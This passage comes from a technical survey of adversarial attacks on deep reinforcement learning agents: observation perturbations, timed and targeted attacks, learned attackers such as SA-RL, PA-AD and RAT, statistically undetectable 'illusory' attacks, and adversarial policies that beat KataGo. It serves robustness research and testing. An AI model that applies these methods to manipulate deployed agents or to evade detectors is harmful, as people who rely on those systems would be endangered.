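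Five years later, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, obtained nearly the same results in Hopper. Their undefended agent's return was 3,081 without perturbation, 2,923 under random noise, 2,035 under the critic attack, 1,763 under the action difference attack and 756 under Robust Sarsa. But the ranking changed in HalfCheetah, where the action difference attack lowered the return from 5,048 to 918 and Robust Sarsa only to 1,049. Because the strongest attack varies by agent, a tester should run all of them and report the lowest return. The worst case can still be lower, since an attacker trained by reinforcement learning reduced the return in Hopper to 79.

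### Choosing when to attack

All the attacks so far alter every observation. If the budget limits the number of altered steps, the attacker also has to decide when to act. An episode of $L$ steps offers $2^L$ choices, far too many to try. Kos and Song had used the agent's value estimate to pick frames. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the gap between the agent's most and least preferred actions:

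$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a|s) - \min_a \pi(a|s).$$

The attacker acts only when the gap $c(s)$ is at least a threshold $\beta$. In Pong, the gap is small while the ball is far from the paddle, because the agent's next move hardly matters. It grows when the agent has to move to reach the ball. For DQN agents, the attacker first converts the action-values into probabilities with the softmax function. At the chosen steps, the attacker looks for a change of about 0.007 per pixel that makes the agent take its least preferred action.

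Lin and colleagues tested this strategically timed attack in five Atari games. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them. They found this rate by running each game with several thresholds and picking the lowest rate that had the full effect. An attacker with only one episode would have to guess the threshold, so the 25% figure assumes some practice runs.

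The rule can also fail because it evaluates each step separately. In the hall from the earlier example, the robot's action-values are 10 for turning left and 8.1 for turning right. With $T = 1$, the softmax function turns them into probabilities of 0.87 and 0.13, so $c = 0.74$. On the ledge, the values are 9 and −10, and $c$ is almost exactly 1. An attacker who sets $\beta = 0.9$ to strike only at the most critical moment does nothing in the hall, so the robot never reaches the ledge and its return stays at 10. With $\beta = 0.7$, the attacker acts in both places and the return falls to −9.

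The threshold is not comparable between tasks either. If every reward in the example were ten times smaller, the robot would behave the same way, but $c$ in the hall would fall to about 0.09.

### Luring the agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues designed the enchanting attack for attackers who want a particular outcome, not just a low return. It still alters one observation at a time but follows a plan for the next $H$ steps.

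The attacker first trains a model to predict future video frames from the current frame and a sequence of actions. This requires recordings of the game but no information about the victim. To plan, the attacker samples 2,000 action sequences, predicts the final frame of each, and keeps the 400 that end closest to the target. It then samples new sequences similar to these and repeats the process to find a good one. The attacker alters the observation to make the victim take the first action of the plan. After the victim moves, the attacker plans again from the new state, so one failed step does not ruin the attack.

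To get targets without picking them by hand, the researchers saved the game, played random actions for $H$ steps, and used the resulting frame as the target. They then restored the saved game and attacked. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where enemies appear at random and the predicted frames were less accurate.

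These targets may have been easier to reach than a real attacker's, since random play had already shown that each one was reachable. Lin and colleagues also give no success rate for an unattacked agent. Over a few steps, the picture may change so little that such an agent would sometimes end close enough to the target to count as a success.

### Attacking through another policy

An attacker without the victim's weights can work on a surrogate policy instead. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways to obtain the surrogate. The attacker can train a policy in the same environment, as Huang and colleagues did, which takes no queries to the victim but requires access to that environment. Or the attacker can query the victim and train a policy to imitate it. For a DQN victim, let $p_i$ be the softmax of its action-values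 for observation $s_i$. The attacker trains the surrogate $\hat{\pi}_\theta$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \sum_a p_i(a) \ln \frac{p_i(a)}{\hat{\pi}_\theta(a|s_i)}.$$

This requires the victim's values for all actions, which someone who only watches it play does not have.

A change that fools the surrogate may not fool the victim. Suppose each change has a 60% chance of working on the robot in the hall, independently of the others. The pit requires two successes in a row, so the attacker's first attempt has a 36% chance of succeeding. Whenever the second change fails, the robot walks back to the hall and the attacker can try again, which raises the share of episodes that end in the pit to 47%. The robot's mean return is then 0.9, compared with 10 without an attack and −9 if every change works.

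An attacker who can query the victim can also estimate the gradient directly, without a surrogate, by moving each input value slightly up and down and recording the change in the loss. This takes two queries per value. An Atari agent that receives four frames of 84 by 84 pixels has 28,224 input values, so a single gradient takes 56,448 queries. Xiao and colleagues use fewer queries by testing a random sample of pixels first and then the neighbours of those with large gradients. They still consider this too slow for attacking a running system, unless the attacker computes a change from a few frames and reuses it on later ones.

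Ezgi Korkmaz has studied perturbation directions that do not depend on the policy. These include ordinary image changes, such as shifts in brightness and contrast, that also lower the scores of trained Atari agents. An attacker can use them without the victim's weights or a surrogate model.

### Choosing which readings to change

FGSM moves every reading by the full $\varepsilon$, whether or not that reading matters in the current state. Some recent attacks adapt the change to the state. Wang and colleagues' 2026 attack on DreamerV3 does this by mixing stored patterns afresh for each frame. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) does it for robots with separate sensor readings. In the paper's opening example, a wheeled robot still reached its goal when an attacker altered all its readings evenly, but it ran into hazards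 and failed when the attacker concentrated the same budget on readings from the front.

Their attack, STAR, computes the direction of each change from the gradient, as FGSM does, but a trained network decides how far each reading moves:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \, M_{\text{soft}}(s) \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s L), \qquad M_{\text{soft}}(s) = \beta M(s) + (1-\beta)\big(1 - M(s)\big).$$

The mask $M(s)$ is 1 for readings that the network marks as critical in state $s$ and 0 for the rest. The weight $\beta$ is fixed between 0 and 1, so critical readings move by $\beta\varepsilon$ and the others by $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$. Both changes are smaller than $\varepsilon$, so any advantage over FGSM must come from where the changes fall, not from their size. The attacker trains the mask by reinforcement learning to lower the victim's return, so STAR combines a one-step gradient with some information about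 long-term effects.

The researchers tested STAR on two simulated four-legged robots, with 20 episodes for each attack. On the first, Aliengo, with $\varepsilon = 0.025$, the average reward per step was 0.941 without an attack and 0.927 under random noise. FGSM lowered it to 0.819, PGD with 20 steps to 0.701, and STAR to 0.622. The second-best attack, which randomly transforms the input before computing each gradient, lowered it to 0.674 and was only slightly more effective than the third-best. The difference of 0.052 between STAR and the second-best attack is smaller than the standard deviation between episodes, which was about 0.08 for both.

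On the second robot, ANYmal, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, STAR lowered the reward from 1.141 to 0.714, a reduction of 37.4%. The best competing attack lowered it to 0.782, a reduction of 31.5%. The paper gives STAR's reduction as 45.4%, but that figure comes from dividing by Aliengo's unattacked reward instead of ANYmal's.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues also derive mathematical conditions for a successful attack and use them to justify STAR's design. The conditions depend on the difference between the attacked and unattacked action probabilities, summed over all actions. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so this sum is zero for every attack, and the conditions do not distinguish strong attacks from weak ones. The support for STAR therefore comes from experiments that compare it with random noise and attacks designed for classifiers. One of these attacks, a version of PGD that maximises the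 KL divergence, is similar to the action difference attack. None of the attacks compared with STAR uses a critic, so it remains open whether STAR does more damage than Robust Sarsa.

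## Finding the worst attack over a whole episode

An attacker can do as much harm as possible at every step and still leave most of the return intact. Suppose a robot has three actions to choose from at the start of a route. The correct action gives a return of 10 and wrong action X gives 8, whatever happens afterwards. Wrong action Y leads to a bridge, where the robot still gets 10 if the attacker leaves it alone, but 0 if the attacker misleads it again.

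An attacker with a perfect critic compares action-values of 10, 8 and 10. These values assume that nobody interferes later, so Y, at 10, looks harmless. This attacker picks X, and the robot finishes with 8. An attacker who plans ahead picks Y, misleads the robot again on the bridge and leaves it with 0.

### The attacker's own decision process

The SA-MDP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, formalizes this kind of planning. It extends an ordinary MDP with a set $B(s)$ of observations that the attacker may show the victim in state $s$. Under a max-norm budget of $\varepsilon$, $B(s)$ contains every observation within $\varepsilon$ of $s$. The attacker is a function $\nu$ that picks an observation $\nu(s)$ from this set. The victim chooses its action according to $\pi(a|\nu(s))$, but the environment transitions from the true state $s$.

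If both the policy and the attacker are fixed, the expected return from $s$ follows the usual recursion:

$$V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|\nu(s))\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s')\Big].$$

The attacker affects only the action probabilities. Now let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest value that any allowed attacker can achieve. What the attacker shows in $s$ places no limit on what it can show in other states. Whatever it does now, it should therefore do its worst from the next state onwards, which gives the Bellman equation for the best attacker:

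$$V_{\min}(s) = \min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V_{\min}(s')\Big].$$

The critic attack minimises the same expression with $V^\pi$, the value without an attack, in place of $V_{\min}$ on the right. It is the best choice for an attacker who will never attack again.

When the number of states is small, a tester can solve the equation by guessing the values, computing the right-hand side for every state, and repeating with the results as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, because the guess affects only the discounted value of the next state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the largest error falls below 1% of its original size after 44 rounds. For the robot on its route, a tester could start from the values without an attack. The first round lowers the bridge's value to 0 and the start's value to 8, as in the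 critic attack. The second round uses the bridge's new value and lowers the start's value to 0.

This equation looks like the one for an agent's best policy, with a minimum in place of a maximum. From the attacker's side, a fixed victim is just part of the environment. The attacker's state is $s$, its action is the observation $\hat{s}$, its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, and the probability of each next state is

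$$\hat{p}(s'|s,\hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\, p(s'|s,a).$$

Any algorithm that trains agents can therefore train attackers. Standard results about MDPs also show that a best attacker exists, and that it doesn't need to act randomly or know anything beyond the current state.

The current state has to include everything that affects what comes next. If the victim has a memory, the state must include its contents. If the budget limits the number of altered steps, the state must also include how many remain. On the robot's route, for example, an attacker with one alteration should choose X, and one with two should choose Y.

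### Why the victim may have no best policy

Finding the best attacker against a fixed policy is a familiar problem, but finding the best policy against its own best attacker is not. Zhang and colleagues show this with an environment of three states in a ring. In each state the agent can stay or move on to the next. It earns a reward of 1 for moving out of $S_1$, for staying in $S_2$ and for staying in $S_3$, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker can show the agent any of the three states at any time. (The transitions printed in the paper's appendix contradict its rewards for $S_2$ and $S_3$, but its text and its values fit these rules.)

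| Policy | No attack: from $S_1$, $S_2$, $S_3$ | Best attack: from $S_1$, $S_2$, $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Move in $S_1$, stay in $S_2$ and $S_3$ | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |

The policy in the first row is the best one without an attack. If an attacker shows the agent $S_2$ when it is in $S_1$, and $S_1$ when it is anywhere else, the agent always takes the action that earns no reward. The same attack works on every deterministic policy that moves in some states and stays in others. Of the eight deterministic policies, only "always stay" and "always move" earn any reward under attack.

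From $S_1$, the random policy beats all eight deterministic policies, though from $S_2$ and $S_3$ it does worse than always staying. So no deterministic policy does at least as well as the random one from all three states. In an ordinary MDP, for any random policy there is always a deterministic one that does at least as well from every state.

The same environment has no policy that is best in every state. Always staying earns 100 from $S_2$ and $S_3$. To match that, a policy that was best everywhere would have to stay whenever it observed either of them. It would also have to stay whenever it observed $S_1$, because if it had any chance of moving, the attacker would show it $S_1$ in the other two states and reduce its return there below 100. But always staying earns 0 from $S_1$, where the random policy earns 50.

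An agent that stays with probability 0.8, whatever it observes, earns about 59, 61 and 60, more than the even mix in every state. Both random policies withstand the attack only because they ignore their observations. A realistic attacker can show only observations close to the true one, so a policy has to act similarly only in states that the attacker can make it confuse. Zhang and colleagues use this to bound the lost return, and the bound motivates one method of training more robust policies.

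The proof covers only policies that react to the current observation. An agent that remembers earlier observations may do better, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues found in a grid world in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021). In this world, an agent had to reach a target worth 1 while avoiding traps worth −1, and the attacker could make any square look like one of its four neighbours. The agent chose its actions from an exact table, so there was no neural network to misread its input. Without an attack it went straight to the target, but the best attacker made it run into a trap repeatedly.

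The researchers then held the attacker fixed and computed a new policy that tracked past observations using eight memory states. This policy earned close to the full reward. They do not report what happens when an attacker adapts to the new policy, so the result shows only that memory helps against one known attacker.

### Training the attacker directly

A walking robot has too many states for a table, so Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained the attacker as a neural network, a method later papers call SA-RL. At each step, the attacker's network receives the true state $s$ and outputs a change $\Delta$. The attacker clips $s+\Delta$ to the allowed set $B(s)$ and passes the result to the victim, which acts on it. The attacker then records the state, the change, the negative of the victim's reward, and the next state. After each batch of steps, PPO updates the attacker's network.

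SA-RL works without the victim's weights or gradients, but it needs the true state, the victim's reward and enough episodes with the victim to learn from. A tester with a simulator has all three, while an outsider may have none.

Zhang and colleagues tested SA-RL on undefended PPO agents in four simulated walking tasks. In Ant, a four-legged robot, the average return over 50 episodes was 5,687 without an attack and 268 under Robust Sarsa, the strongest earlier attack. SA-RL lowered it to −872. In HalfCheetah, the figures were 7,117, 489 and −660. Robust Sarsa mostly stopped the robots from moving forward, whereas SA-RL made them run the wrong way.

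The researchers call their attack "optimal" in quotation marks because a network trained by PPO only approximates the best attacker. They attacked 28 agents across the four tasks, most of which had some form of robust training or a memory. Robust Sarsa did more damage than SA-RL to five of them, so SA-RL had not found the best attack on those five. For example, the return of an undefended Walker2d agent with a memory fell from 2,785 to 1,259 under Robust Sarsa, but only to 1,523 under SA-RL. SA-RL also had more attempts, since its figures are the lowest from 100 to 200 trained attackers per agent, compared with 30 trained critics for Robust Sarsa.

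### Separating the plan from the perturbation

SA-RL has much more to learn when observations are images, because the attacker must output a change for every input value, and an Atari agent has 28,224 of them. Most of these changes have almost no effect on the victim, so the attacker's early attempts probably all earn about the same reward and give it little to learn from.

An altered observation affects the return only through the victim's action, so showing the victim $\hat{s}$ instead of $s$ is equivalent to replacing the action probabilities $\pi(\cdot|s)$ with $\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})$. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), Sun, Zheng and colleagues use this fact to split their attack, PA-AD, into two parts. A director, trained by reinforcement learning, selects a change to the victim's action. An actor, which needs no training, then searches for an allowed observation that produces this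 change.

If the victim always takes its top-rated action, the director simply names a target action $\hat{a}$, and the actor looks for the observation that puts this action furthest ahead of the others:

$$\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \Big(\pi(\hat{a}|\hat{s}) - \max_{a\ne\hat{a}} \pi(a|\hat{s})\Big).$$

This is an ordinary targeted attack on a classifier, and the attacker can solve it approximately with gradients. For robots with continuous actions, the actor minimises the distance between the victim's action and the target.

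If the victim draws its actions at random, the director outputs a direction $d$ in the space of action probabilities. With three actions, the direction $(-1, 1, 0)$ means taking probability from the first action and giving it to the second. The entries must add up to zero because probabilities always add up to 1. The actor then moves the victim's probabilities as far as it can in that direction:

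$$\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \|\pi(\hat{s})-\pi(s)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big(\pi(\hat{s})-\pi(s)\big)^{\!\top} d = \|\pi(\hat{s})-\pi(s)\|\,\|d\|.$$

If the director has chosen a good direction, moving the action probabilities as far as possible along it does not weaken the attack. The expected value in a state is the average of the action-values, weighted by the action probabilities, so it changes at a constant rate along any direction. A longer step in a direction that lowers the value therefore lowers it more. Sun and colleagues prove that a perfect director and an actor that solves its problem exactly are together as strong as the best attacker in the SA-MDP.

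The director still receives the full image, so the set of states is as large as before. But an Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director picks one of at most 18 targets instead of choosing 28,224 numbers. The advantage is smaller for walking robots, whose observations contain far fewer numbers. PA-AD needs more access to the victim than SA-RL does, because the actor uses the victim's network to find each altered observation.

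Sun and colleagues attacked 13 Atari agents and gave SA-RL and PA-AD the same number of training steps. PA-AD produced the lowest average score for all 13. In Pong, a DQN agent scored 21 without an attack, −14 under the best of the step-by-step attacks, 20 under SA-RL and −21 under PA-AD. In RoadRunner, the scores in the same order were 46,278, 5,765, 43,615 and 0. Some of the differences between PA-AD and the step-by-step attacks were tiny. In Seaquest, for example, the average was 2,304 under PA-AD and 2,337 under the best step-by-step attack, and both scores varied by more than 800 between episodes. SA-RL barely affected most of the agents, though it might have done more with longer training.

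The budget in the Pong test was 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a twentieth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. In 11 of the 13 tests it was less than half a level, so rounding the altered pixels to the nearest level would remove the attack. Neither a screen nor an 8-bit camera can reproduce such small differences, so an attacker would have to change the numbers inside the victim's software after it has converted the image.

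On the walking robots, the two learned attacks are closer. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes for undefended PPO agents.

| Task | Readings | No attack | Action difference | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
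| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

PA-AD has its largest lead in Ant, which has the most readings, as expected from the argument about the size of the search. SA-RL did more damage in HalfCheetah, so a tester who has the victim's weights should run both. Sun and colleagues also attacked a robustly trained Ant agent, whose return was 2,511 under SA-RL and −1,296 under PA-AD.

### Making the victim do something in particular

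An attacker may want to cause a specific harm rather than minimise the agent's return. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, give the example of a robot that collects coins. An attacker can minimise its return just by keeping it away from the coins, but a more dangerous attacker might steer it into a bomb. If the reward function doesn't account for bombs, minimising the return gives an attacker no incentive to do this.

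Earlier targeted attacks required the attacker to supply a target state or policy. Lin and colleagues' enchanting attack steers the agent to a chosen state, and a 2019 method by Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin makes the agent imitate a given policy. An attacker who wants a robot arm to close a window instead of opening it may not have a policy that does this, so RAT trains one from comparisons between short recordings.

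Each comparison states which of two recordings, $\sigma^0$ or $\sigma^1$, is closer to the desired behaviour. A reward model $\hat{r}$ learns to predict the answers using the formula

$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{e^{\sum_t \hat{r}(s^0_t,a^0_t)}}{e^{\sum_t \hat{r}(s^0_t,a^0_t)} + e^{\sum_t \hat{r}(s^1_t,a^1_t)}}.$$

If the predicted rewards add up to 2 for one recording and 1 for the other, the model gives the first a 73% chance of being preferred. RAT then uses the predicted rewards to train an intention policy $\pi_\theta$, which shows how the robot would act if the attacker controlled it directly. The attacker's network learns to alter observations so that the victim acts like the intention policy, by minimising

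$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[h(s)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\big)\Big].$$

Another network outputs the weight $h(s)$ and learns which states matter most for producing the desired behaviour. All of these parts train at the same time.

In RAT, the intention policy plans for the long term, and the attacker only imitates it one state at a time. This could be a weakness when the budget is small, because the intention policy may choose a route that depends on an action the attacker cannot make the victim take, even when a different route would have been possible. Bai and colleagues prove that training converges under certain conditions, but only to a point where small adjustments no longer improve the loss, which may not be the strongest attack.

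They tested RAT on simulated robot arms in eight tasks involving doors, windows, drawers and taps. In one set of tests, the attacker had to make the arm move an object to a place far from its intended goal. In the other, it had to make the arm do the opposite of what it had learned. The researchers adapted SA-RL and PA-AD to the same aims, once with RAT's kind of learned reward and once with the true reward for the desired behaviour. Averaged over the eight tasks, the success rates were:

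| Attack | Reward | Moving the object elsewhere | Doing the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAT | learned | 85% | 91% |
| SA-RL | learned | 13% | 14% |
| SA-RL | true | 63% | 24% |
| PA-AD | learned | 1% | 26% |
| PA-AD | true | 1% | 23% |
| Random noise | none | 0% | 1% |

With the true reward, SA-RL beat RAT on two of the object-moving tasks, including one where it succeeded 99% of the time and RAT 72.5%. The learned reward is therefore responsible for part of SA-RL's poor results with it. PA-AD almost never moved an object to the chosen place, even with the true reward, so its strong results in Ant and Atari do not carry over to every attack goal. Bai and colleagues think that SA-RL and PA-AD struggle because the attacked victim visits different states from those the desired behaviour would visit.

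The intention policy accounts for most of RAT's advantage. Without it, the success rate on four tasks fell from 81–99% to 0–22%. Removing the learned weights lowered the rate by 8 to 11 percentage points on the two object-moving tasks, but barely changed it on one opposite-behaviour task and slightly raised it on the other.

A computer program made the comparisons in these experiments and was always correct. RAT used 9,000 comparisons for each object-moving task and between 1,000 and 7,000 for each of the others. People would make mistakes and take a long time to make thousands of comparisons, so an attacker who relies on human judgement may succeed less often. The attacker also needs the victim's weights, because the gradient of the imitation loss passes through the victim's network.

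Bai and colleagues also attacked Decision Transformers, agents that learn from recorded episodes and predict each action from the sequence so far. In their examples, a simulated cheetah runs backwards and a two-legged walker balances on one foot.

### Hiding the attack in the sequence

An attack that can't be detected in any single observation may still be obvious from the sequence. Suppose an attacker can shift an agent's apparent position in a grid world by one square. The agent is in square 5, and the attacker shows it square 4. The agent steps right to square 6, and the attacker shows it square 7. Each shift is within the budget, but the agent appears to have moved three squares in one step, which the environment does not allow. A detector with a model of the environment could raise an alarm.

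*Illusory Attacks* (2022) therefore examines whether a statistical test on the sequence could reveal the attack. The paper describes its attacks as undetectable even with large budgets. This is possible when every sequence of observations is exactly as likely with the attack as without it. No test on the observations can then do better than guessing, however large the changes are.

Suppose a robot starts each episode in room A or room B, with equal probability. In room A the charging dock is on the left and a pit is on the right, and in room B they are swapped. The robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching the dock and -10 for falling into the pit, so it turns towards the dock. An attacker shows it the wrong room every time, and then shows it the dock when it is in the pit. The robot ends up in the pit in every episode, but it still sees each room half the time, turns the correct way for the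 room it sees, and then sees the dock. Only something outside the observations, such as the reward, could expose the attack.

Staying undetectable can reduce the damage an attacker does. If the robot starts in room A 80% of the time, an attacker who always swaps the rooms will show it room A in only 20% of the episodes. Over 50 episodes, a detector would count about 10 starts in room A instead of about 40. To keep the frequencies right, the attacker can show room A whenever the robot is in room B, and show room B in a quarter of the episodes that start in room A. The robot then observes room A 80% of the time but goes the wrong way in 40% of the episodes. Its average return is 2, compared with 10 without an attack and −10 when the attacker always swaps the rooms.

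*Illusory Attacks* describes a 2022 study by Russo and Proutiere as perhaps the most similar earlier work. Russo and Proutiere alter actions rather than observations, in small control systems subject to random disturbances. They also base detection on whether the resulting sequences are statistically equivalent to normal ones.

The best attacker in the SA-MDP never needs to act at random and needs to know only the current state. An attacker who wants to avoid detection may need to act at random and remember earlier steps. In the two-room example, it has to choose at random which of the starts in room A to disguise. In the grid world, it has to remember which square it showed last, so that the next square it shows is one the agent could have reached from there.

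## Beating an agent through an opponent's legal moves

An attacker who cannot alter the victim's observations may still be able to act in the victim's view. A driver, for example, can't directly edit the pixels in another car's camera but can choose where to steer. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied this kind of attack in two-player games, where the attacker controls the victim's opponent and makes only legal moves. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to make one particular victim lose.

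### Training against a frozen victim

In a two-player game, the next state depends on the attacker's action $a_\alpha$ and the victim's action $a_\nu$. As in the SA-MDP, a victim with a fixed policy $\pi_\nu$ is part of the attacker's environment:

$$T_\alpha(s'|s,a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu|s)\, T(s'|s,a_\alpha,a_\nu).$$

Here the attacker makes moves in the game instead of altering the victim's observations. Gleave and colleagues had the attacker play many games against a frozen copy of the victim, with a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a tie. As in SA-RL, they trained the attacker's network with PPO and without access to the victim's weights.

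A policy can beat the victim without being good at the game. Suppose a victim plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, an opponent who always plays paper earns $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$ per game. Two perfect players would average 0. The victim's exploitability is the amount by which its worst opponent beats that average, which is 0.25 here. But the opponent who always plays paper loses every game to anyone who plays scissors. In a large game, nobody can compute the worst opponent, so an adversarial policy gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

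### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had learned by self-play, which means training against older versions of their opponents. The robots trained for 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps, while each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many.

In one game, a runner has to reach a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. The adversarial blocker dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal one. In a sumo game between humanoid robots, where falling means losing, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of episodes, less than the best normal opponents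 did.

The researchers tested opponents that moved at random or not at all, to check whether the runner lost simply because it had never seen such an odd opponent. These opponents won less than 1% of episodes in the blocking and sumo games, so oddness alone was not enough there. In a penalty shootout they won as many as 30% to 50%, so oddness may explain part of the adversary's success in that game.

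In another control experiment, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by fixing its observed position at a typical starting value. The normal blocker then won 78% of episodes, up from 47%, but the blinded runner won 99% against the adversary. The adversary therefore wins by influencing what the runner observes rather than by physically blocking it.

The researchers also recorded the activations inside the victim's network. They fitted a mixture of 20 normal distributions to activations from games against an ordinary opponent, then used it to measure how likely the activations from other games were. The adversary produced the least likely activations. But a randomly moving opponent produced activations that were only slightly more likely, and it almost never won the blocking game, so unusual activations alone don't explain the attack.

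Adversaries did much worse in a sumo game between four-legged robots, where the victim observes 15 numbers for its opponent's joint positions instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues take this as evidence that attacks get easier as the attacker controls more of the victim's observation. However, a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, which may explain some of the difference.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a runner retrained only against the adversary no longer played well against the normal blocker, and even one retrained against both lost to the normal blocker more often than before. When the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. They won by tripping the runner, which is closer to what a blocker is supposed to do.

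### Searching with the victim's own network

The robots were not especially good at their games, so poor training might have explained their vulnerability. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

KataGo's neural network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program also explores continuations with Monte Carlo tree search, which adds one position at a time to a tree. Its search budget is the number of positions it explores per move, called visits. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

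To add a position, the search walks down the tree from the current one. At position $x$, it picks the move leading to the position $c$ with the highest

$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha\, \hat{\pi}(c|x)\, \frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar{V}(c)$ is the average estimated value of the positions explored from $c$ onwards, $S$ counts these positions, $\hat{\pi}(c|x)$ is the network's probability for the move, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves the search has rarely tried.

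Normally, the program uses its own network for both players. The attackers changed this: on the victim's turns, their search draws a move from the victim's network. They need to run that network on any position they like, but they don't need its weights or gradients. (Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access.)

Suppose a move sets a trap that any competent player would avoid, and the attacker loses if the trap fails. An ordinary search assumes a competent reply, so it puts the attacker's chance of winning near 0. If the victim's network falls for the trap 90% of the time, the modified search puts that chance at 90%.

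The attacker's training then goes as follows:

1. Start with a randomly initialised network, since the attacker has no access to KataGo's weights.
2. Play games against a frozen early version of KataGo that uses no search, choosing moves with the modified search.
3. Train the attacker's network to match the outcome of its search and to predict the winner, using only positions where it was the attacker's turn. The aim is to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it.
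4. When the attacker wins often enough, switch to a later version of KataGo, and eventually give KataGo more search.

At first the attacker loses almost every game, but it can still learn from them because the network also predicts other things, such as which player will own each point on the board.

The modified search treats KataGo as if it played without searching, so it underestimates a victim that does search. A more accurate variant runs a full search for the victim at each of its turns, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's search budget. The first version, with 600 visits per move, was enough for the main results.

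### The ring of stones

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this attacker tricked KataGo into passing while behind on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. A new attacker trained against the patched program found a different weakness.

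Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a player who fills the last empty point next to an enemy group removes the whole group. The new attacker places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as even an amateur would, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

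This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits. It also won 72% of 50 games against KataGo with 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Human amateurs can beat the attacker, so it is clearly not a stronger Go player than KataGo. Wang and colleagues regard this pattern, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs and amateurs beat the attacker, as a sign that an attack exploits a specific flaw.

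The same attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without any training against them. These rates are low, but the attacker's search still modeled its opponent as KataGo, and a player this weak would normally never win.

People did much better. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai, so an attacker can find a weakness in an open program and exploit it in a closed one.

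### Measuring robustness by the attacker's compute

A perturbation attack has a budget $\varepsilon$, but an opponent who only makes legal moves does not. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, propose measuring a policy's robustness by how much compute it takes to train an opponent that beats it:

$$R_p(\pi) = \min\big\{\, C(\pi_{\text{adv}}) : \Pr(\pi_{\text{adv}} \text{ beats } \pi) \ge 1-p \,\big\}.$$

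$C$ is the compute used in training, and the opponent may use no more compute per move than the victim. Dividing $R_p$ by the victim's training compute makes victims comparable. At $p = 0.5$ this ratio can't exceed 1, because repeating the victim's training would produce an equal player that wins half the time.

Nobody can try every way of training an opponent, so each successful attack gives only an upper bound on the victim's robustness. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the original cyclic attacker used 10% of its victim's compute (the earlier study estimated 14%). The attacker won 97% of its games, so by the newer estimate KataGo's relative robustness at $p = 0.03$ is at most 0.1 and could be far lower.

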